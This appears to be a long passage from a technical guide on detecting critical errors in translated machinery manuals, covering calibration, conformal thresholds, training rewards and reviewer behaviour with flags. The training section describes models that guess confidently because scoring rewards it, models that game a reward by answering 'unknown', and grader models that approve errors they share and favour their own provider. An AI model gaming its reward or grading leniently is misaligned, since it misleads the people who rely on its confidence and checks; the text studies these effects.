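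The record should also include how many experts marked each error. Sarti and colleagues recommend using several sets of human labels to control for personal preferences, and setting thresholds on the same kind of text as the test uses. The professional editors in their study probably disagreed mostly about style, so experts who look only for critical errors should agree more often.

The test also needs good translations written by people, because a detector may flag free wording as an error. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) describes a system that checks for accuracy, fluency and consistency errors in three separate passes, and labels a segment error-free if no pass finds an error. The system ranked post-edited translations first, but ranked translations that people had written from scratch in the middle, behind many machine translations.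 Human labels were not yet available, so it was unclear whether the from-scratch translations were worse or the system was penalising freer wording.

### Results by language and document type

An average over languages can hide large differences between them. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial services that choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each. The services classified 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. A service handled a request automatically if the probability of its chosen answer was at least 0.9, and otherwise passed it to a person.

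OpenAI's gpt-6-luna handled 59% of the English requests, 36% of the Swahili ones and 27% of the Javanese ones. Lower accuracy explained only part of the difference. Even among requests that the services classified correctly in both languages, they handled the English version more often, by 9 to 12 percentage points on average. The ECE of gpt-6-luna in every other language was within 1.8 points of its ECE in English, so it did not reveal this difference.

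Most of the answers that the services handled automatically were right, so the main problem was unnecessary review. On a second task, judging how two sentences relate, the same threshold was dangerous, and 29% of gpt-6-luna's accepted answers in Urdu were wrong. Yao and colleagues studied classification rather than translation, but a publisher that uses one threshold for 20 target languages could have both problems at once.

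Setting a threshold for each language helps only if there are enough labelled requests. When Yao and colleagues chose thresholds that gave exactly 5% errors on half of the requests, the error rate on the other half exceeded 5% in about half of the trials, because such thresholds have no safety margin. Thresholds passed a stricter statistical test in more than half of the trials only with at least 300 labelled requests per language, and only for two of the three services.

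Document type matters as well. *In the Blind* (2026) used documents from the 2025 WMT competition and reported that xCOMET found 46% of the errors that people had marked, but only 20% of its marks were right. On Sarti and colleagues' Italian Wikipedia texts, it found fewer of the errors but raised fewer false alarms. The languages and translation systems also differed, so the type of text isn't the only possible reason. A publisher can't predict from either result how well the flags will work on a maintenance manual, so it should test them on procedures, parts lists and warnings separately, in each language it sells.

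### Blind audits and retests

Once the system is in use, reviewers' corrections show how many flags were right, but they don't reveal errors in unflagged text. A blind audit can find these errors. An expert checks a random sample of unflagged segments mixed with flagged ones, with all the marks removed, because an expert who knew which segments were unflagged might read them less carefully.

In the 2,000-segment example, a random sample of 300 from the 1,815 unflagged segments would contain one or two of the 10 remaining errors on average, and would have a 16% chance of containing none. Finding none supports an error rate below about 1% in the unflagged segments, which could still mean 18 errors. Recall could then be as low as 90 out of 108, or 83%. Results from several manuals can be pooled as long as the system and the kind of text stay the same.

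Small audits can't estimate error rates precisely. Oksanen checked 20 unflagged passages in farm-machinery manuals and found differences in two, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%. The check showed that unflagged text contained some errors, but it was too small to estimate how many.

A publisher should repeat the test after every change to the model, prompt or termbase. Oksanen's back-translation model became much worse at revealing weakened obligations after further training, although its standard quality scores improved. Two of the services tested by Yao and colleagues returned a dated version name with every answer, but the name "gpt-6-luna" includes no dated version, so a customer cannot tell from it whether OpenAI has changed the model. A publisher that uses such a service should also repeat the test on a fixed schedule. It should keep the test segments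 private and never use them to tune prompts or thresholds, since the flags would then look better calibrated than they are.

### Conformal thresholds and new product lines

Conformal methods set a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee, whatever the quality of the model's scores. Suppose a publisher has 99 known critical errors and wants to miss no more than 10% of future ones. The procedure is short:

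1. Run the detector on the 99 errors and record the risk score of each.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the tenth-lowest score as the threshold, and flag every segment that scores at least that much.

If the next critical error comes from the same source as the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The detector misses it only if it ranks in the lowest ten, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%. This guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores lower the threshold and produce more false alarms.

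For a target of 1%, the publisher would use the lowest score of all. With 99 errors, it could not guarantee a lower rate, because n examples cannot support a guarantee below 1/(n + 1). *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) points out this limit for a system that translates ordinary language into formal logic. When no threshold meets the target, that system accepts nothing, which for a manual would mean reviewing every segment.

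The guarantee is weaker than the one from 300 errors without a miss. It holds on average over all the sets of 99 errors the publisher might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a threshold that misses errors at more than the guaranteed rate. Catching all 99 errors shows only that the miss rate is at most 3%, at 95% confidence.

It is also an average over all kinds of text. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, used conformal methods to put ranges around automatic quality scores. One set of ranges was meant to contain the human score 90% of the time but did so only 24% of the time. The conformal correction raised this to 90% overall, but the figure for the worst translations was still below 50%. Separate corrections for each language pair removed the differences between languages. Correcting by quality worked less well, probably because the software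 had to estimate the quality of each new translation. A publisher can avoid that difficulty by using only known critical errors to set the threshold, as in the procedure above, and can keep a separate set of errors for each language.

All of this depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the known and future errors were equally likely to come in any order. A new product line breaks this assumption. If a maker of hydraulic presses starts to sell gas turbines, its 99 known errors all come from press manuals. In a turbine manual, the model may confidently use the German name for a venting valve where the text means an engine's air supply. Such errors can have lower risk scores than almost any of the 99 and fall below the threshold, and the calculation does not detect the change.

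Kotte tested thresholds for accepting answers from language models that extracted names from text or answered questions. The thresholds were meant to keep errors among accepted answers at or below 10%. When Kotte set them on one dataset and used them on another, the error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 runs. These were hard cases, with error rates of at least 40% before any answers were filtered out. A method that adjusts the threshold after each observed error did no better, although it had helped when the data changed gradually.

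A monitor that received the correct answer in every case, including those it had withheld, met the target in all 16 runs. Reviewers correct only the flagged text, so a publisher has that much information only if someone reads everything. For the first manuals of a new product line, the publisher should therefore have every segment reviewed and record the detector's scores without acting on them. The publisher can then use the critical errors that reviewers find to set the new threshold.

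## Training models to flag the right passages

The errors that reviewers find can also serve as training examples, so that the next version of a model flags similar passages. During training, software scores the model's output and adjusts the model to produce output that scores higher. If the score counts only correct answers, training encourages the model to guess.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model has to state the torque for the cover bolts, and its best guess, 25 Nm, has a 20% chance of being right. If a correct value earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the guess earns 0.2 points on average and "torque missing" earns 0, so guessing scores higher on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

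Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this incentive helps explain why models state falsehoods with confidence. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". OpenAI's blog post about the paper, also called *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors.

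Errors also arise earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. The torque for one bolt on one machine is a similar kind of fact.

The proposed remedy is to deduct t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is

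p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a deduction of 1 point, and 90% to 9 points. The earlier threshold for the bleed-valve sentence, a one-in-50,000 chance of error, corresponds to a deduction of 49,999 points.

Telling a model the penalty for wrong answers does not stop it from answering too often. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, stated the scoring rule in the prompt for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more questions as the penalty rose. But with a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

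In the same experiment, each model also answered twice and declined if it judged its two answers inconsistent. This check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised its score under a stated 1-point penalty from 0.18 to 0.30, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed its benefit.

A translation model can flag a passage as uncertain and still give its best guess, so it need not give up a correct answer to flag one. But if training scores only the translation, it doesn't reward accurate flags. Human ratings may even discourage them, because annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025).

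### Adjusting scores after training

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged and corrects its confidence scores. The publisher collects segments that experts have judged, compares the model's confidence with the outcomes, and fits a formula such as

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)). With only two numbers to fit, a and b, this needs relatively few labelled segments. But as long as a is positive, the segments stay in the same order, so a sentence with *Splint* for "lock pin" stays near the bottom of the reviewer's list if the model was almost certain of it.

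Changing the order requires new information. One option is to train a second model to predict, from the source text and the answer, whether the first model's answer is right.

### Fine-tuning on marked errors

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of one task. For xCOMET, the error-marking model that Sarti and colleagues tested, the examples included translations in which people had marked the wrong words and their severity. Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023), in *xCOMET*, describe the training in these steps:

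1. The model reads the translation with the source text, a reference translation or both.
2. For each token in the translation, it gives a probability to four labels: correct, minor error, major error and critical error.
3. The software compares these probabilities with the human labels and adjusts the model to reduce the loss.

For n tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/n) × Σ α(y) log p(y)

where y is the human label for a token, p(y) is the probability the model gave that label, and α(y) is a weight. Most tokens are correct, so without weights a model could reach a fairly low loss by labelling everything correct. A larger weight on critical errors makes missing one more expensive.

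Critical errors were rare in the data, so Guerreiro and colleagues added artificial ones. They replaced translations with unrelated sentences or repeated a phrase up to ten times. A reviewer would notice most of these errors immediately, but could miss a dropped "not" because the rest of the sentence is intact. The training data also included an existing collection with subtler changes, but a publisher would still need to add errors typical of manuals.

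Experts have marked translation errors in only a few languages. Juraska and colleagues trained GemSpanEval, Google's error-marking model, on professional annotations that exist for only seven language pairs, with translations into English, German, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Simple quality scores, mostly from non-experts, cover nearly 50 pairs but don't show where the errors are. *SiniticMTError* (2025) adds marked errors for translations into Cantonese and other languages. A publisher that sells in 24 languages would have to create its own data for most of them.

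*Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) proposes having language models write the annotations. This is much cheaper, but the trained checker is likely to miss any errors that the annotating model cannot detect.

### Rewarding honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that earned most. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence s with each answer. The reward is

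R = y − (s − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. A correct answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − s)², and a wrong one earns −s². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − s)²] − (1 − p) × s² = p² − (s − p)²

The term (s − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence, s, equals the true chance of being right, p, so the model earns the most by stating its confidence honestly. The remaining term, p², grows with p, so the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The table shows this for "lock pin", using invented probabilities.

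| Answer | Chance of being right | Stated confidence | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sicherungsstift* | 80% | 80% | 0.64 |
| *Sicherungsstift* | 80% | 100% | 0.60 |
| *Sicherungsstift* | 80% | 50% | 0.55 |
| *Splint* | 20% | 20% | 0.04 |
| A word certain to be wrong | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of background. They removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two-thirds of the questions. Answering these incomplete questions resembles drafting a manual from incomplete engineering data. They then tested the model on complete questions of the same kind and on six other datasets. In the table, ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

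| Training | Accuracy, same kind | ECE, same kind | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward greatly improved calibration and reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its expected calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. On unfamiliar datasets, calibration error remained large even with the new reward, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to contradictory answers. For a new product line, such a model might assign 90% confidence to a torque of 25 Nm in one draft and 90% to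 40 Nm in another.

Later work reports similar gains. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), confidence training cut the rate of wrong answers given with over 50% confidence by more than a factor of ten. Most of the remaining errors had low confidence, so a threshold could catch them. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) extends the method to give several answers, each with a probability, which could suit a source sentence with two readings.

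### Rewards that encourage giving up

If the reward leaves out the point for a correct answer, an honest model scores −p(1 − p) on average, where p is its chance of being right. It can do better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which scores 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a small model without that point, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

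If the squared term counts double, a model that honestly reports its chance p of being correct gets an average reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below 50%. On difficult questions, the model could then score better by answering "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Training with such a reward, rather than on correctness alone, reduced accuracy on questions with missing background paragraphs from 63% to 53% for the easiest group and from 21% to 10% for the hardest. The drop in accuracy varied widely, from almost none on one set of maths problems to near-total on another.

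"Unknown" is sometimes the right answer in a manual, as with the missing torque for the cover bolts. Tan and colleagues leave open whether training should reward a model for giving that answer with full confidence. For manuals it should, but only after software or a person has confirmed that the value is missing. Otherwise the model could earn the reward by answering "unknown" whenever a value is hard to find.

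The squared term also has little effect close to certainty, where the thresholds for dangerous passages lie. If a passage has a 99% chance of being right and the model states 99.99%, the exaggeration lowers its reward by only 0.0001 points on average. An alternative reward in the same study gives s for a correct answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, where s is the stated confidence. Under it, the same exaggeration lowers the average reward by 0.036 points, about 370 times as much. Training with this alternative produced good calibration on one maths dataset, but on a harder one the model solved only 33% of the easiest problems, compared with 53% for the model trained on correctness alone.

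These experiments used small models and mostly questions with short answers that software can check. Translations need a judge to decide whether they are correct, and Tan and colleagues warn that mistakes in judging correctness can affect the model's confidence. If the judge accepts *Splint*, training rewards the model for stating 99% confidence in it.

A publisher with thousands of translations that experts have judged may not need reinforcement learning to train its checker. When the right label is known, training directly on a scoring rule such as the Brier score reaches the same optimum with less random noise, according to *Narrow Decision Models* (2026). Reinforcement learning makes more sense for the translating model, which keeps producing new sentences that someone has to judge.

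### Where training examples come from

Every source of examples leaves out some kinds of error.

| Source | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' corrections | Errors in passages someone read | Errors in unflagged passages nobody read |
| Recall records | Errors that reached users | Errors nobody traced to the text |
| Planted errors | The exact place and type of each error | Errors the planting method cannot produce |
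| Authors' answers to queries | The meaning the author intended | Ambiguities nobody asked about |

Reviewers' corrections are the most plentiful training data, but they can mislead a model because they cover only the segments that reviewers read. In the earlier example of 2,000 segments, the 1,815 that nobody read contained 10 critical errors. If developers label those segments as correct, the new model will learn not to flag the kind of error that the old one missed.

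A random audit can correct this bias. If experts read one in five of the unflagged segments, or 363, each segment they read should count five times in training. The audit would find about two of the 10 errors, which would then count as ten. A model learns very little from two examples, so the publisher should pool audits from several manuals.

Reviewers correct matters of taste as well as errors, so they should record whether each correction changed the meaning. Otherwise the model will learn to flag passages for their style.

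Recall records concern real products and sometimes real injuries, but they are few, and some, like the DePuy notice, give little detail about the error. They are probably most useful as patterns for planted errors. A publisher could use the Berlin label "non-modular cemented" to create hundreds of labels in which "non-" might apply to only the next word or to the next two.

A model trained on planted errors learns how the planting software works as well as what an error looks like, as the WMT competitions showed. A publisher should plant errors using several methods, and reserve the errors from at least one method for testing.

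Authors' answers are the only reliable evidence of what an ambiguous sentence means. Questions that an author considered pointless are useful too, because they show what not to flag. But all these examples come from passages that someone already suspected were ambiguous, so a model trained on them won't learn about ambiguities that nobody suspected. To find some of those, several engineers could separately interpret a random sample of instructions and compare their interpretations.

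### Too many flags, familiar flags and rare languages

If the reward gives a point for every error caught and deducts nothing for false alarms, the best strategy is to flag everything. If the reward is the share of correct decisions, flagging nothing scores well because most segments have no error. Weighting the reward by the severity of a possible injury would make the model flag almost every dangerous passage, and those are already on the mandatory reading list. It is better to train the model to give accurate probabilities and account for possible harm afterwards, when setting the thresholds for flagging. The publisher can then change the thresholds without retraining the model.

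A model can also learn to flag only what past reviewers noticed. Suppose reviewers accept *Abblaseventil* in a press manual because it is approved in the termbase. The next model, trained on their decisions, stops flagging the term. Fewer people then read those sentences, and the lack of corrections looks like further evidence that the term is right. A random audit breaks this cycle only if the auditor knows something the reviewers didn't, so an engineer who has the press's drawings should take part.

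Calibration can be worst where a publisher has the fewest labeled examples. *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation* (2025) describes a model that was overconfident in an incorrect Filipino translation. The English describes a bus that travels to Sintra and stops at Cabo da Roca, but in the translation the bus starts from both places. The same mistake in a procedure could reverse the direction of a flow.

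Languages with more data can have problems too. Marashian and colleagues found that the calibration error of Aya23's token probabilities was 0.08 for Hindi and 0.27 for Japanese. Further training may also damage skills it does not cover. When Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 500 written analyses of uncertainty before reinforcement learning on maths, its accuracy on unrelated datasets was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without that step. A publisher that trains its model on German and Spanish corrections should therefore test Finnish again, even though the Finnish data haven't changed.

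### Self-flagging or an independent checker

A model that flags its own translation can use information that an outside checker lacks, such as how close the word *Sperrstift* came to being chosen. Without special training, though, its flags are poor. Marashian and colleagues asked two models to list the doubtful words in their own translations, without telling them that the translations were their own. The models' F1 scores for finding errors were only 0.12 and 0.14.

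Training helps, but neither of the two approaches compared by Damani and colleagues was consistently better. The model that stated its own confidence was slightly better calibrated on unfamiliar datasets than the separate confidence model. For maths, the separate model was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, scoring 0.78 to 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Both started from the same base model, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an independent checker would perform.

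A checker needs to be independent of the translator because it may otherwise share the translator's mistakes. Suppose a translation contains 100 critical errors and the checker normally finds 90% of them. If its mistakes are unrelated to the translator's, about 10 errors remain. If it would have made 50 of the errors itself and approves them, about 55 remain: those 50 and about five of the others.

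*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this effect when one model graded others. The grader marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answer, and it inflated scores especially for models from its own provider.

Adding more checkers helps less than their number suggests. If the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then k checkers provide about as much information as

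k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For the nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation was 0.39, which gives 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten models, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. The errors of the most accurate models were even more closely related, including those of models from different providers.

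A different type of model may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision-making model. Looking for contradictions between models has the same weakness. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that an error the models consistently share produces no contradictions.

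These studies tested general grading and classification, so the correlations could be higher or lower for translated manuals. A publisher can measure them by running the translating model and every checker on the same known errors, then counting the errors that all of them miss. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find shared mistakes before choosing how to combine the votes.

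The publisher should use both the model's own flags and a separate checker, and let either one send a passage to the reviewer. It should also run checks that do not rely on a language model's training, such as Oksanen's program for comparing numbers and units. For the lock pin, checking the translation against a parts list that gives the approved German name beside the part number would catch *Splint* even if every model used it.

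## What a flag should show and how reviewers respond

When checking software finds *Splint* where the parts list has *Sicherungsstift*, it can colour the sentence, show a score, highlight the word, or add a note with the approved term. A reviewer can correct the word in seconds using the note, but has to look for the problem again if the software only colours the sentence.

### What a flag can contain

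| Content | What the reviewer learns | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Colour on a sentence | Something may be wrong here | Where, what and how serious |
| Number, such as 71 | How the sentence ranks against others | Where, what and how serious |
| Highlighted words | Where the problem may be | What is wrong with them |
| Reason | What kind of problem it may be | Whether the reason is correct |
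| Competing readings | What each reading would permit | Which one the author meant |
| Question to the author | Which decision is missing | The answer |

A score helps the software sort segments, but reviewers gain little from seeing it. They may take a score of 71 to mean a 71% chance that the sentence is right, but few scores are that well calibrated.

The most useful content for a flag depends on the kind of doubt. For low confidence, the software can list the alternatives from repeated translations and how often each occurred, so a reviewer who knows the machine can spot *Splint* as the wrong part. A terminology flag should give the approved term and the product it belongs to. A flag on an unsupported statement should show the claim and either the line in the drawing that contradicts it or a note that no document gives the value. A flag on an ambiguous sentence should list each reading,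 because an engineer who sees only one would not understand why the software highlighted "or".

Evidence in a flag can mislead reviewers or fail to change what they do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), on how people check AI answers, cites research in which citations increased trust even when the support was weak. A flag should therefore name the document and quote the relevant line. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that shows the evidence for each claim in an AI's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance on its text did not change significantly. They may have been too busy learning the interface to make many edits. Even so, a reviewer who sees that a torque value has no source may leave it in, so the software should block publication until someone resolves the flag.

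### A complete flag for the bleed-valve instruction

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Sentence | Do not open the bleed valve until the pressure is below 0.5 bar and the fan has stopped or the lock pin is installed. |
| Type of doubt | Ambiguity in the original |
| Severity | Death or permanent injury |
| Reading A | The pressure must be below 0.5 bar. In addition, the fan must have stopped or the pin must be installed. |
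| Reading B | An installed pin is enough, whatever the pressure. |
| Where they differ | The pin is installed and the pressure is 0.5 bar or more. |
| Question | May a technician open the valve at 0.5 bar or more if the lock pin is installed? |
| Who can settle it | The design engineer responsible for the valve |
| Status | Open; do not publish this sentence in any language |

The severity comes from the machine's risk analysis, not the translation model. The flag has no confidence score, because a model can assign high confidence to one reading of an ambiguous sentence. It also has no recommended answer, because a reviewer under time pressure could accept the model's guess without asking the engineer.

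A reviewer with 185 flags will not want to read nine fields for each. The software can show one line, such as "Ambiguous original, risk of death: ask design engineering", and show the other fields on request. The reviewer then only has to forward the question. Because the flag is attached to the English sentence, one answer resolves it for every translation.

### Highlighted words in two experiments

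Researchers have mostly tested simpler flags than this one. The largest recent experiment, *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), involved 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six of them prepared the human-made highlights, 24 post-edited the main texts, and 12 judged the results. The main texts were 325 segments from social media posts and biomedical abstracts.

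The 24 post-editors worked in four groups, with three people per group in each language:

- No highlights.
- Highlights from xCOMET, the model trained on human error annotations.
- Highlights from the translation model's own uncertainty, measured by dropout variance.
- Human-made highlights, which marked words that at least two of three other professionals had changed.

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster. Differences between individuals mattered more, and the translators who were fastest in a trial task generally stayed fastest. After the main task, everyone edited a few more texts without highlights. Two-thirds of those who had used highlights had been slower with them than without them on biomedical texts, by up to a factor of two, and the same proportion had been up to three times faster with them on social media posts. Sarti and colleagues suggest that highlights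 in biomedical texts led translators to check terminology, which was slow, while problems of style were quick to fix. A manual is closer to the biomedical texts in this respect.

The researchers had also planted 13 critical errors, for example by changing "no significant differences" to "significant differences" in Dutch. Translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of these errors than those without. Overall quality ratings hardly reflected the improvement, and most translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed.

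In *Smarter edits?*, Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) found much the same with eight professional English-to-Dutch translators. Each translator edited eight texts of about 200 words, two in each of four conditions. One kind of highlight came from xCOMET, and the other marked the words a language model would have changed. In the final condition, the translator could also see the model's correction and accept it with a click.

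| Condition | Planted critical errors fixed | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 62.5% | not applicable |
| xCOMET highlights | 90.6% | 2.7 |
| Highlights from corrections | 90.6% | 3.4 |
| Highlights with corrections shown | 84.4% | 4.1 |

Neither speed nor overall quality differed significantly between the conditions. Each condition included 32 chances to fix a planted error, so the percentages correspond to 20, 29, 29 and 27 errors fixed. The small drop when corrections were visible may be chance.

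Translators clearly preferred to see corrections. Six of the eight thought corrections made them faster, although their measured speed did not improve on average. The translators accepted about half of the suggestions and tended to treat a wrong one as a matter of taste rather than a distraction. That tolerance is risky in a manual, because a fluent correction of an ambiguous sentence would hide the ambiguity from the reviewer. Corrections suit terminology flags, where the software can offer the approved word.

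Preference was also a poor guide to accuracy. Translators rated the highlights from corrections as more accurate than xCOMET's, but xCOMET's better matched the changes that unaided translators made. The colours were not quite comparable, because xCOMET used yellow for minor errors and orange for major ones, while the correction method gave no severity and the researchers made all its highlights yellow. A publisher should avoid using the same colour for "minor" and "severity unknown".

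For safety-critical manuals, the results on planted errors matter more than the lack of a speed gain. But highlights would probably cover fewer such errors in practice than they did in either experiment. In van Tellingen and colleagues' study, xCOMET marked only 11 of the 16 planted errors and the correction method marked 10, so the researchers added the missing highlights by hand. In the QE4PE experiment, dropout variance marked all 13 planted errors, but a person had written them, and a translation model is more likely to be uncertain about someone else's wrong word than about its own.

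### Why human-made highlights helped only modestly

Human-made highlights were meant to show how useful highlighting could be with an almost perfect detector. They matched translators' edits best, but translators who used them were not consistently faster and did not find them much more useful.

One reason is that the highlights marked what earlier editors had changed, including matters of taste. A "major" highlight meant all three editors had changed the word, and a "minor" one meant two had. A clumsy phrase that everyone rewrote could therefore rank above a wrong number that one editor missed. Translators who saw human-made highlights changed only 37% of the highlighted characters in Italian and 26% in Dutch.

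A highlight also leaves most of the work to the translator, who still has to read the source text, work out what is wrong and find a better wording. Translators could not rely on the highlights to catch every error, and some reported that after noticing missed ones they had gone back to checking every sentence, which takes as long as working without highlights.

Overall quality also had little room to improve, since post-editing brought most segments close to the highest possible rating in every group. With three translators per group and language, the experiment could not have reliably detected a small benefit. It did not test flags that give reasons, competing readings or questions, so it cannot show whether those would help more. But it suggests that a more accurate detector alone would not make highlights much more useful.

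### Grades for whole segments

*Introducing Quality Estimation to Machine Translation Post-editing Workflow* (Liu, Dai and Li, 2025) reports the most favourable result on speed. Thirty-one translation students edited short news texts translated from English into Chinese. In one task they had no quality information, and in the other the software graded each segment A (good), B (medium) or C (poor). The students took 1.27 seconds per source word without the grades and 0.95 with them, a reduction of a quarter.

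The grades may not account for all of the improvement, because the graded task always came second, a week after the other, when the students had already practised with the software and the type of text. Liu and colleagues also did not measure the quality of the finished translations, so the students could have saved time by reading A-grade segments less carefully. That would be acceptable in a news text, but not in a manual, where an A-grade segment could be missing a "not".

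Some of the 12 students interviewed said they used the grades after editing, to check whether they had missed anything. One student found the grades unreliable and felt they slowed her down. Consulting flags after editing is a promising approach for manuals, because the reviewer has already read the sentence without knowing what the software predicted.

### Reviewers who stop reading unflagged text

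*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that relying too much on software can cause. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by accepting *Splint* because the software suggests it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the software did not flag it. Omission is the greater danger with flags, because unflagged text looks as if it has passed a check.

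The QE4PE experiment gives some idea of how flags change reading. The table compares how much of the text translators edited when they could see the human-made highlights with how much the group without highlights edited in the same places. The figures for unmarked text are derived from the published ratios.

| Share of characters edited | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Marked text, highlights visible | 37% | 26% |
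| Marked text, no highlights visible | 18% | 28% |
| Unmarked text, highlights visible | 8% | 6% |
| Unmarked text, no highlights visible | 3% | 11% |

The Dutch translators with highlights edited unmarked text about half as much as those without. They may have read it less carefully or made fewer unnecessary changes. The Italian translators with highlights edited more everywhere. With so few people in each group, personal habits could explain part of the difference, but a publisher can't assume that its reviewers will all react to flags the same way.

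The planted errors in *Smarter edits?* show how much depends on whether translators keep reading unmarked text. Suppose highlights cover only the 11 of 16 errors that xCOMET actually found, and translators fix 90.6% of those. If they read unmarked text as carefully as translators without highlights, they will fix 62.5% of the other five, and about 82% overall. If they stop reading unmarked text, they will fix none of the other five, and about 62% overall, which is no better than having no highlights.

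Professional reviewers may be less prone to over-reliance than the participants in many studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance in nine studies and none in four. All four had experts working on tasks that fitted their jobs, whereas many of the nine had paid online participants with no stake in the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that over-reliance seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. A reviewer who signs for a manual has a reason to read it carefully, though a deadline encourages rushing.

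Another safeguard is to have people decide before they see the software's advice. *Trusting the Tool* lists this among the methods that reduce over-reliance. For the dangerous passages that always need review, the reviewer could read each sentence without marks, record a decision, and only then see any flags. This takes longer, so it would be hard to justify for a whole manual.

### Reviewers who ignore flags

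The opposite risk is that reviewers who see frequent false alarms learn to dismiss flags without reading them. Translators in both highlighting experiments complained about the highlights. In the QE4PE study, several called them "more of an eye distraction", and editing took longer as the highlighted share of the text grew. In *Smarter edits?*, three of the eight translators felt that highlights slowed them down, mainly because they had to identify and delete incorrect ones. They edited about half of the highlighted passages. In the earlier example of 2,000 segments, 49% of the flags were right, so the reviewer would see false alarms about as often as these translators saw highlights they left unedited.

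These complaints don't prove alarm fatigue, the gradual loss of response to frequent alarms. The main task in the QE4PE study lasted two weeks, and each translator in *Smarter edits?* edited only eight short texts, so neither study can show how someone responds after thousands of flags. But a reviewer who has dismissed hundreds of harmless flags has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

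Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing* reports that the translation company Unbabel shows only high-confidence highlights on difficult text, such as marketing copy, where free translations cause false alarms. ModelFront, which sells quality-estimation software, has its customers release automatically approved segments without human editing, and its chief executive argues that translators should edit the rest "without distractions or biases". Both companies have a commercial interest in their approach. In manuals, hiding low-confidence highlights is reasonable where an error would be harmless, but not for a pressure limit, where even a small doubt matters.

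A publisher can reduce false alarms without hiding serious doubts. When reviewers dismiss a flag, they should be able to choose a reason with one click. If they dismiss 95% of flags about number formats, someone should correct the rule that produces them. The translators in *Smarter edits?* wanted to switch assistance on and off. A publisher could allow this for style and low-severity flags but keep high-severity flags visible until someone decides on them.

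### Feedback for people who know only one of the languages

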